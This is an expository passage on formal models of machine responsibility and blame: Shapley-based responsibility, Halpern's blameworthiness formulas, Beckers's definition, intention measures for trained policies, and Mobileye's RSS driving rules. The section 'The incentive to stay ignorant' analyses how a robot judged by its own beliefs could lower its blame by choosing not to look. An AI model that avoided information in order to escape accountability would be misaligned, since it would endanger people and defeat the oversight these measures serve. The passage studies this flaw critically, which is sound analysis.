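A regulator could set λ equal to the harm that a crash does to everyone except car 2. When car 1 brakes, the crash probability is exactly 0.12 plus car 2's degree of responsibility, so raising λ by one has the same effect on car 2 as making a crash one unit worse for it. Car 2 would then brake when the harm to everyone else is greater than 24, which is also when braking is better overall, counting everyone including car 2.

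This works only because car 1 is doing its part. Suppose car 1 has a human driver who does not brake, and a crash would do 5 units of harm to people other than car 2. If car 2 brakes, it gives up 2 units of reward and lowers the crash probability by 0.4. Including car 2's own loss of one unit, the expected harm falls by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 units, so car 2 should brake. But its degree of responsibility falls by only 0.24, because half of the Shapley average is calculated as if the human had braked. With λ = 5, braking therefore saves car 2 only 0.4 + 0.24 × 5 = 1.6 units, less than the 2 it gives up, so it drives on and the crash is certain. A penalty on the crash itself would have made car 2 brake, but the formula assigns part of the avoidable risk to a driver whose choice λ does not affect.

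Another option is to state a limit on the harm and let a learning procedure find the price. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, train groups of agents that share a budget for some cost, such as collisions or electricity. All of them face a common multiplier λ. After a round of training, the procedure compares the cost C with the budget d and updates the multiplier to

λ + β(C − d), or to zero if that is negative,

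where β is the size of the step. The price therefore rises while the agents exceed the budget and falls while they are below it.

If a regulator allowed a crash probability of 16% at the junction and adjusted the weight λ in Mu and Najib's utility in this way, λ would fluctuate around 24 and car 2 would brake about half the time. A limit of 10% would be unattainable because the cars crash 12% of the time even when both brake, so λ would keep rising forever. Someone still has to choose the limit, but people without technical training can debate a 16% risk of a crash much more easily than a λ of 24.

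Cao and colleagues separate the size of this penalty from how it is divided among the agents. Each agent has a responsibility share, the shares add up to one, and an agent with a larger share receives more of the penalty. In their opening example, two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect a package. With equal shares, both may wait. The procedure adjusts the shares to increase the sum of the agents' rewards, so the robot without the urgent package learns to give way.

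They tested the method on four simulated tasks with between 3 and 400 agents, including one with four cars that share a limit on safety events. Learned shares gave the highest average total reward in all four tasks, beating both equal shares and a method that learns a separate penalty weight for each agent by up to 29%. The electricity and driving tasks stayed within their limits. In the electricity task, the method gave larger shares of the penalty to two buildings that were cooling too much. They then cooled less, which made them more comfortable and lowered the district's consumption. The averages come from three training runs per method, or six for the driving task, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

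In this work, a share of responsibility depends on what the agents would lose by adapting, and it determines who should give way from now on. In Mu and Najib's model, a degree of responsibility depends instead on how much of the risk an agent could have prevented. The two measures can assign more responsibility to different agents. If the car with the better brakes were also carrying a patient to hospital, it might be allowed to drive on under the learned shares while the other car had to brake, but it would still be more responsible by the Shapley value if neither car braked.

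## Judging a choice by what the system believed

In the snowy junction example, Mu and Najib assume that each car knows how well both cars' brakes work. Real agents are often mistaken about such things, and people usually consider this when they assign blame. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug seems less to blame if nobody could have known of the danger than if the packet carried a warning. Several proposals, many of them involving the computer scientist Joseph Halpern of Cornell University, therefore calculate blame from what the agent believed. An artificial agent's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world and to the effects of its actions.

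### Causes as equations

These proposals describe a situation with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how some of them depend on others. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. The equations are:

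- Suzy's rock hits the bottle if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits the bottle if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit it.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

Setting the variable for Suzy's throw to "no" and solving the equations again shows what would have happened if she had not thrown. Billy's rock now hits, so the bottle shatters anyway. Suzy would therefore not count as a cause of the damage under a test based only on whether the bottle would have survived without her throw, even though her rock broke it.

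Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that avoids this result by holding other variables fixed during the test. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit anything. The version that Chockler and Halpern use also allows other variables, within limits, to take values they did not actually have.

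### Degrees of responsibility and blame

These imagined changes are the basis of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. If an act is a cause of an outcome, its degree is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0. Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, but if five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and one more switch would have reversed it. Each voter's degree is therefore 1/6. If the candidate actually wins 6–5, k is 0 and each voter in the majority has a degree of 1.

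Under the yes-or-no test for passive responsibility, the voters in the 11–0 case would not be responsible. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them some responsibility, but less than in a close vote. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. Their sum is 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second.

The degree of responsibility also depends on how much detail the model includes. With the three equations above, Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1, because her throw is decisive if we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses. In a simpler model that records only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, her degree is 1/2, because Billy's throw has to change before hers becomes decisive.

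An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what it believed, but its degree of blame does. To calculate blame, Chockler and Halpern take the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation it considered possible before acting, weight it by the probability the agent gave that situation, and add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

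Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the merits of the alternatives out of their measure of blame. By that measure, President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that judging him morally would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### Discounting blame for the cost of the alternative

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) also consider the agent's alternatives and what the agent would lose by choosing them. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but most people would not blame him.

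Let a be the act the agent chose, a′ an alternative, and c(a) and c(a′) their expected costs. Let δ be the amount by which, according to the agent's beliefs, a made the outcome more likely than a′ would have. If a made it no more likely, δ is 0. The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

The overall degree is the largest value that any alternative gives. N scales the costs and must be greater than the cost of every act.

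Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine along a busy corridor or take a longer way round. It believes that it has a 0.10 chance of bumping into someone in the corridor and a 0.02 chance on the longer route, which takes three minutes more. If one minute is one unit of cost and N is 10, a robot that takes the corridor has a degree of blameworthiness of

(0.10 − 0.02) × (10 − 3)/10 = 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056.

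A second robot could have lowered its risk by 0.06 at no cost but didn't, so its degree of blameworthiness is 0.06 for every N. Which of the two robots is more blameworthy depends on N.

| N | First robot: 0.08 less risk for 3 minutes | Second robot: 0.06 less risk for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 12 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 30 | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| Very large | close to 0.080 | 0.060 |

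The larger N is, the less the cost matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and call the size of the discount somewhat subjective, but give no method for choosing N.

The formula also leaves out how bad the outcome is. If a collision is as bad as H minutes of delay, the longer route has the higher expected utility when 0.08 × H is more than 3, so when H is above 37.5. With N = 10, the first robot's blameworthiness is 0.056 whether H is 10 or 1,000, even though it made the right choice if H is 10 and a serious mistake if H is 1,000. Using a larger N for more serious outcomes would only raise the first robot's degree of blameworthiness toward 0.08.

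The formula is also not enough to choose a route. The act that the agent believes to be safest always has a degree of zero, because no alternative would lower the risk. Any riskier act has a degree above zero, because N is always greater than the extra cost, so the discount can reduce the blame but not remove it. A robot that minimised its blameworthiness would therefore take the longer route even if that added an hour. To trade safety against time, a designer would still have to weigh blameworthiness against reward, as Mu and Najib do with λ, or set a limit on blameworthiness.

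Using beliefs helps with Frankfurt's case of Black and Jones. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith, but Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Jones knows nothing of Black, he believes that Smith will live unless he acts, so his blameworthiness is high. If he is certain that Black would succeed, his blameworthiness is zero, even though he intends to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, partly because nobody can be that certain in practice.

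A machine that used the formula would need probabilities and costs for many situations. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) proposes learning both from records of past decisions. The method assumes that people choose an option more often the higher its expected utility, and infers utilities from their choices. Judgments of blame could then reflect old habits. If hospital porters have always rushed through the busy corridor, the system may infer that saving three minutes is very valuable, and so assign less blame for doing the same.

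### When nobody could have prevented it alone

The formula can also give every member of a group almost no blame for something the group could easily have prevented. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish. He believes his own restraint would make almost no difference, so his blameworthiness is close to zero.

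Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate a degree of blameworthiness for the whole group before dividing it among the members. They compare the probability of the outcome as things stood with its probability after some joint effort, such as installing sensors or fining people who overfish. They then reduce the difference according to how hard that effort would be to organise. If no two fishermen speak the same language, organising it may be so hard that the group is hardly blameworthy. Whether the fishermen would have wanted to make the effort doesn't affect the result. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

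In a worked example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven. Five vote against it and it fails, although everyone agrees it should have passed. The first member believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that if n members applied social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, every member's chance would rise by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost 2,000.

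Friedenberg and Halpern's figures are consistent with a cost scale of N = 5,000. If all seven members apply pressure, each of the others' chance of voting yes rises to 95%, and the bill's probability of passing rises by about 0.453, even if the first member still votes no. The pressure costs 700, so the group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or about 0.390. The table shows how the figures change with a member's beliefs, costs and vote.

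| Difference from the first member | Group's degree | Member's own degree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n percentage points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others have only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the third row, the group could have done less, so its degree falls. The member's own degree rises slightly, because her own vote matters more when persuasion is weak.

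Each row uses a different member's beliefs or costs, so the individual degrees do not add up to a common total. A committee that wanted to divide a single penalty would need one set of beliefs for everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that this could be society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe.

### Beckers's definition for AI systems

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, looks for a definition that people can apply to AI systems and that the systems can use in their own decisions. He assumes that a system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. Such a system is responsible for an outcome if it also meets two conditions:

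- Causal condition: its action caused the outcome.
- Epistemic condition: it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely while making the system less likely to cause it.

Beckers uses his own definition of causation. An action causes an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. There must also be an alternative action that would not have produced the outcome by the same route.

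He compares this definition with two others. In Braham and van Hees's definition, an agent is responsible if it failed to minimise its chance of causing the outcome. The other definition combines Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach with a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation. In that one, an agent is responsible if it failed to minimise the chance of the outcome itself.

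A bomb case counts against Braham and van Hees's test of responsibility. The bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin believes there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on the first switch. He turns on the second, which makes the explosion certain, and the colleague leaves the first off. Because of the wiring, turning on the second switch causes the explosion only if the first is off, while leaving the second off helps to cause the explosion if the first is on. Given his belief, the assassin therefore had a 40% chance of causing the explosion by turning on his switch and a 60% chance by leaving it off. Braham and van Hees's test finds him not responsible, although he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Beckers counts him as responsible, as do Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner.

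A firing squad in which every rifle is loaded counts against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of responsibility. Each marksman is certain that the others will shoot, so none believes that his own shot affects the chance of death, and nobody is responsible under their test. All the marksmen are responsible under the second half of Beckers's epistemic condition, because each could have avoided being a cause without making the death more likely. Avoiding being a cause matters in Beckers's definition only when the outcome is equally likely either way, so it never justifies letting a harm become more likely, though someone who cares only about outcomes might object that refusing to shoot would have helped nobody.

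Two further cases concern causation. In one, Alan loads Bill's gun, but Bill doesn't shoot. Carl, who shoots only if Bill does not, kills a prisoner with his own gun. Halpern and Pearl's later definition counts Alan's loading as part of a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have lived if Alan had left the gun empty and Bill had tried to fire it. In the other, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. The same definition counts only the leader's act as a cause, since without it nobody would have fired. Beckers's definition doesn't count Alan's loading as part of a cause, but it does count the acts of every member of the gang.

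Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It compares the chosen action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, using the agent's own probabilities. If several alternatives tie, it uses the one least likely to cause the outcome. The degree is

(increase in the chance of the outcome) + α × (increase in the chance of causing it),

where α sets the weight of the second term, which counts as zero if it is negative. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough. The first expected the second to shoot with a probability of 0.1, and the second expected the first to shoot with a probability of 0.9. Their degrees are 0.9 + α and 0.1 + α, because the first had much more reason to think that the victim's life depended on him.

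Beckers leaves out costs because he treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame. If the hospital robot takes the busy corridor and knocks someone over, it is responsible however long the other route would have taken. His definition can identify a responsible agent, but a judgment of blame would need a further step, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's discount.

### Looking for intention in a trained policy

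A calculation of blameworthiness can also treat a side effect like an aim. In the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. If costs are ignored, diverting it gives the agent a blameworthiness of 1 for that death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. The agent in the trolley problem would have diverted the trolley even if nobody had been on the other track, so it does not intend the death.

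Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, but a driving program that has learned by trial and error does not come with a readable list of either. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) looks for evidence of intention in what such a program does. It models the program's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. A policy picks an action for each state.

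The method compares the car's policy with the most and least dangerous policies available. Let P be the probability of a collision under the car's own policy, and let Pmax and Pmin be the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted policy could give. Two numbers follow:

- Scope of agency: Pmax − Pmin
- Intention quotient: (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

Suppose that at one moment the most dangerous driving would lead to a collision with probability 0.9, the safest with probability 0.1, and the car's own driving with probability 0.7. The scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. For a whole sequence of events, the method averages the scope over all the moments. It also averages the quotient, but gives more weight to moments when the car had more influence. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an average scope of at least 0.5 in their experiment before drawing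 any conclusion. A quotient of 0.75 or more is then evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less is evidence against it.

One test of the method used a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk, where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient for this crash was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the result. The method then generated similar scenarios by varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. Across all 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50 over five runs, enough to count as evidence of intention. The test also compared this policy with two others.

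| Policy | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The method clearly separates dangerous driving from careful driving, but the original crash provided too little evidence for a conclusion. The evidence against the first policy comes from how it drives in other situations.

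A high quotient also does not show that the car was trying to hit anyone, because a car optimized only to arrive quickly, with no weight given to pedestrians, might drive in nearly the same way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the agent's beliefs and claim to offer only incomplete evidence of intention. A stronger check would use policies with known goals, some trained to hit pedestrians and others trained only to arrive quickly. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 work on the safety, fairness and accountability of autonomous systems, also models intention with a Markov decision process.

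A different test could separate these two cars. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other act would have been just as good for the agent as the one it chose, had that other act guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not have started the fire if he could have had the money without it, so he intended to get the money. He would still have started it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Similarly, a car that wants to hit the pedestrian would be just as satisfied with braking if the collision were certain anyway, while a car in a hurry would still prefer not to brake.

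Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone, and *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies their approach to language models. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells the user to call an ambulance. If the model changes its advice when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it intended the user to call one. The behavioural definition is equivalent to the one based on beliefs and utilities only if the agent adapts optimally to such changes in the situation. A model that repeats its advice out of habit would seem not to have intended the call.

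Finding that an outcome was unintended does not clear the agent of blame either, because Ward and colleagues capture only what lawyers call direct intent. A broader notion, indirect intent, includes side effects that the agent knew were almost certain, such as the destruction of Alice's car.

Some trained policies may not have beliefs in the relevant sense. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses agents that learn which actions bring reward without building a model of the consequences. One legal definition of intention requires an agent to want an outcome, believe that its act might cause it, and act because of that belief. A reward could be treated as the want and the effects of training as the belief, but the paper concedes that this may be too loose a use of the word "belief".

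### The incentive to stay ignorant

An agent judged only by its beliefs may do better by not finding things out. Suppose the hospital robot can take either of two equally long corridors. A patient is practising walking in one of them, and the robot has no idea which. The chance of a collision is 20% in the patient's corridor and zero in the other. If the robot does not look, it believes each corridor has a 10% risk, so its blameworthiness is zero whichever it takes. If it looks and takes the empty corridor, its blameworthiness is also zero, but nobody is at risk.

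A robot that minimises its blameworthiness therefore has no reason to look, and if looking takes any time, it has a reason not to. An agent that maximises expected utility, by contrast, looks whenever a tenth of the harm from a collision outweighs the time lost by looking. Like the maximin rule in the warehouse, the blame rule makes the robot ignore information it could use.

If a robot will take the left corridor in any case, looking first raises its expected blameworthiness. Half the time it would see the patient there, and its blameworthiness would be 0.2 instead of zero. With costs fixed, new information can raise or lower an act's blameworthiness in a particular case but can never lower it on average, because blameworthiness is the largest of several quantities, each of which is either zero or proportional to a difference between two probabilities.

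Explicitly requiring knowledge for blame does not remove the incentive not to look. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argues that an agent is blamable for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent it. A robot that did not look could have avoided the patient, but it is not blamable because it did not know which corridor to take. This is reasonable if the robot had no way to look, but much less reasonable if it chose not to.

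One reply is to judge an agent by the beliefs it should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several beers, believes he is safe to drive and runs someone over, and a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about a drug. In both cases they would replace the agent's own probabilities with better ones, and their formula works with any probabilities. Chockler and Halpern likewise imagine a lawyer arguing that a doctor should have known of a drug's side effects and checked the patient's blood pressure.

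Someone must then decide how much an agent should have known. A doctor should read the warnings that come with a drug, but can't read every paper on it. A standard that is too demanding would punish honest ignorance. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' test carries a similar risk, because it uses the investigator's model of the world instead of the car's beliefs. A car that drives on because its camera missed the pedestrian could have a high quotient and appear to have hit the person on purpose.

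Another reply is to treat finding out as one of the agent's possible actions. The robot's alternatives then include "look, and take the empty corridor", which has no risk of a collision. If looking takes one minute and N is 10, a robot that sets off without looking has a blameworthiness of 0.10 × 9/10 = 0.09. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula needs no change, since they allow an action to be a whole strategy. It also takes into account the time spent looking, so the robot would not be very blameworthy for skipping a long search.

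However, this works only if the agent suspects there may be something to find. A doctor who has never considered that a drug might have side effects believes that checking the patient's blood pressure would make no difference, so failing to check doesn't make the doctor more blameworthy. The only way to hold an agent responsible for risks that never occurred to it is to judge it by a standard other than its own beliefs.

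With a machine, it may also be more useful to judge the people who decided what it could know. A robot can't check for patients without a camera, and it can't account for them at all if its model doesn't include them. If a manufacturer knew that people use the corridors but left out the camera to save money, its choice raised the risk by its own estimate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula then applies to the manufacturer, with the price of the camera as the extra cost. A manufacturer could try to escape blame in the same way, by never testing how often its robots hit people, but it would struggle to claim that the possibility had never occurred to it.

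## Self-driving cars designed not to be at fault

To judge an agent by the beliefs it should have had, someone must first write those beliefs down. Three engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to do this for driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for what a driver may assume about other road users and must do when danger arises. A car that follows the rules should never cause a collision, but it will not necessarily have as few collisions as possible.

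The engineers chose this aim because no car can rule out every collision. A car with others on all sides cannot stop any of them from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. But it can take reasonable care, which is what tort law (the law of compensation for harm) already requires of people. RSS turns that duty into five rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
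2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

RSS leaves the choice of route and speed to an ordinary planner, which maximises some measure of progress and comfort. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to combine the two, in which a monitor checks whether the car is at a safe distance. If it isn't, a simple backup controller carries out the response that RSS prescribes, and the planner takes over again once the distance is comfortably safe. In this design no amount of reward makes up for breaking a rule, whereas the car at the snowy junction could accept more responsibility in return for enough reward.

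### The safe following distance

Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs time to react, may still be speeding up during that time, and then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The symbols are:

- d: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v and u: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
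- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b: the least the rear car will brake after that
- B: the most the front car may brake

The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Before braking, the rear car covers 15.4 m and speeds up to 31.5 m/s. It then needs another 124.0 m to stop, while the front car stops in 56.3 m. The safe gap is therefore about 83 m, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

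This result depends heavily on the two braking rates.

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most 6 m/s² | At most 8 m/s² | At most 10 m/s² | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 64 m | 83 m | 94 m | 139 m |
| 6 m/s² | 23 m | 42 m | 53 m | 98 m |
| 8 m/s² | 2 m | 21 m | 32 m | 77 m |

If the rear car assumes no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it must treat the front car as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

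The 2 m entry is wrong. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the formula compares only the cars' stopping positions. A rear car with better brakes can stop behind the front car's final position and still hit it on the way there. In this case, the rear car is doing 31.5 m/s after half a second and the front car 27 m/s. The gap keeps shrinking for another 2.25 seconds, by 6.2 m in all. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front car, and the formula is correct when that holds. Koopman and colleagues add a term for the other cases. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded their work and employed Weast.

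### Danger, response and blame

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS calculates a safe sideways distance in much the same way, by assuming that each car swerves towards the other during the response time and then brakes sideways. If each can accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² for half a second and then slow at the same rate, each moves 25 cm. The cars therefore need 50 cm between them, plus a small margin.

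A situation is dangerous when the lengthwise and sideways distances between two cars are both unsafe. Each car's proper response, meaning what it must then do, depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car is following another in the same lane, the sideways distance was already unsafe and the lengthwise distance has just become so. The rear car must brake by at least b once its response time is over, and the front car must not brake harder than B. If two cars are driving almost side by side and one moves toward the other, the sideways distance has just become unsafe, so the car moving across must stop. The other car already complies by staying in its lane.

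A car is responsible for a crash if it did not respond properly. When one car hits another from behind, the rear car is responsible if it failed to brake, but the front car is responsible if it cut in too closely, even if the damage is the same in both cases. The test does not involve intentions or degrees of belief.

At a junction, a car on a side road must be able to stop before it enters the main road, and a car on the main road may assume that it will stop. But a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to stop.

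Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) reported Intel's claim that the formula, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), could bring certainty to questions of liability and blame. That certainty comes partly from RSS itself defining who counts as responsible, and courts do not have to accept its definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules to agree with how people interpret the law, but they support this with examples and do not test it against people's judgments.

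### Why nobody collides if everybody complies

Suppose two cars are in one lane with a safe gap between them. Before they can collide, the gap must become unsafe. At that moment, it is still just large enough for the rear car to react and stop without a collision, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B. If the rear car responds properly, either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops and may not set off until it is. Either way, the cars start again from a safe gap, so the same argument applies the next time it becomes unsafe.

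The argument extends to many cars because each proper response only limits what a car may do, so a car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the strictest. This would fail if, for example, the rules also required a front car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because it might also have to brake for the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if every road user complies, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the lengthwise part of the argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

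The guarantee is weaker for a single complying car among ordinary drivers. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof places constraints on all traffic participants, and real drivers often bend such rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that just over half of drivers in traffic recordings from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, kept strictly to a rule about safe distance. Most of the others broke it slightly.

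The physical assumptions can fail too. Koopman and colleagues list sudden ice, fading brakes, a front car that slides backwards down a hill, and a boulder that falls on the road and abruptly stops the front car. Taken literally, the definition of responsibility gives odd results in these cases. The car that hits the boulder slows down faster than B, so it is responsible for being hit from behind. A car that meets sudden ice cannot brake at rate b, so it is responsible even though it could not comply, contrary to the principle of alternative possibilities. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, leaves such events out of the scenario. A car is not responsible for a crash caused by a comet, just as it is not responsible for another driver's reckless cut-in.

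Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that when visibility is limited, there may be crashes for which no one is clearly responsible. For example, a car may be following another at 30 m/s when the front car swerves to reveal a stationary car. The following car was at a safe distance from the front car, but it needs at least 60 m to stop even if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 10 m/s². RSS allowed it to assume that the front car was also keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead, so it is not responsible if it can neither stop nor swerve. The front car drove badly but was not in the crash. This situation could not arise if everyone complied with RSS.

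### Why Mobileye rejected a statistical guarantee

A company could instead test safety by driving many miles and counting the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they think the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. The company would then have to test its cars for a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would not be conclusive, because a car that averages one in that time has about a 37% chance of having none. The company would also have to repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

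They do not think simulation solves the problem. A simulator may predict one driving program's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about the next program, which may make a rare manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not model. They also want to be able to explain why a car killed someone, and a low accident rate does not explain that.

These are good reasons not to rely on mileage alone. But RSS does not provide the missing accident rate, which still depends on how often other drivers break the assumptions and how often the car misjudges a distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep a statistical target for the sensors of one fatality in a billion hours. They argue that a car with several independent sensing systems could meet this target, and that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check this.

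### From a company's rule to a standard

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions in models of road safety. Jack Weast of Intel had chaired the working group for over two years. When he stepped down, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair, according to the group's status report (IEEE (2022)).

The standard covers much less than RSS. It sets out the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Two years before publication, IEEE (2020) had planned to include methods for checking conformance and an example of a conforming model. A company can meet the standard without using RSS, and an IEEE white paper applies the assumptions to several different models. IEEE has since added a guide to choosing values for the assumptions and, in 2025, an amendment. IEEE warns that following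 the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

Mobileye's web page *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* (RSS) lists a standard from an industry alliance in China that bases its definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response on RSS. The United Nations took a different approach in Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation treats a collision as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver would have prevented it. This test depends more on whether the crash was avoidable than on whether the car broke a rule.

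*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that leave part of the driving to computers elsewhere. According to Elektrobit (2026), a software company that works with Mobileye, Mobileye's self-driving system was being tested in Europe and North America in February 2026. CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reported that Mobileye would start with about 100 cars in one American city in 2027 and hoped to have roughly 17,000 within five years. A fleet of that size could show how often such cars crash, including when they are not at fault.

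### Slower traffic

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If cars 5 m long all drive at 30 m/s with gaps of 83 m, each lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour. That rises to about 1,700 with the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep, and to about 2,300 with the 42 m gap that better brakes would allow.

The few independent figures come from simulation. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) compared three strategies at a junction without traffic lights. Under the RSS strategy, the average delay was about 20 seconds with only 200 vehicles per lane per hour. When traffic rose from 400 to 800 vehicles, hardly any more got through, because the junction was already blocked. The paper's own strategy did better, but its cars could communicate to settle which went first, so the comparison does not show how much of the delay came from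 caution.

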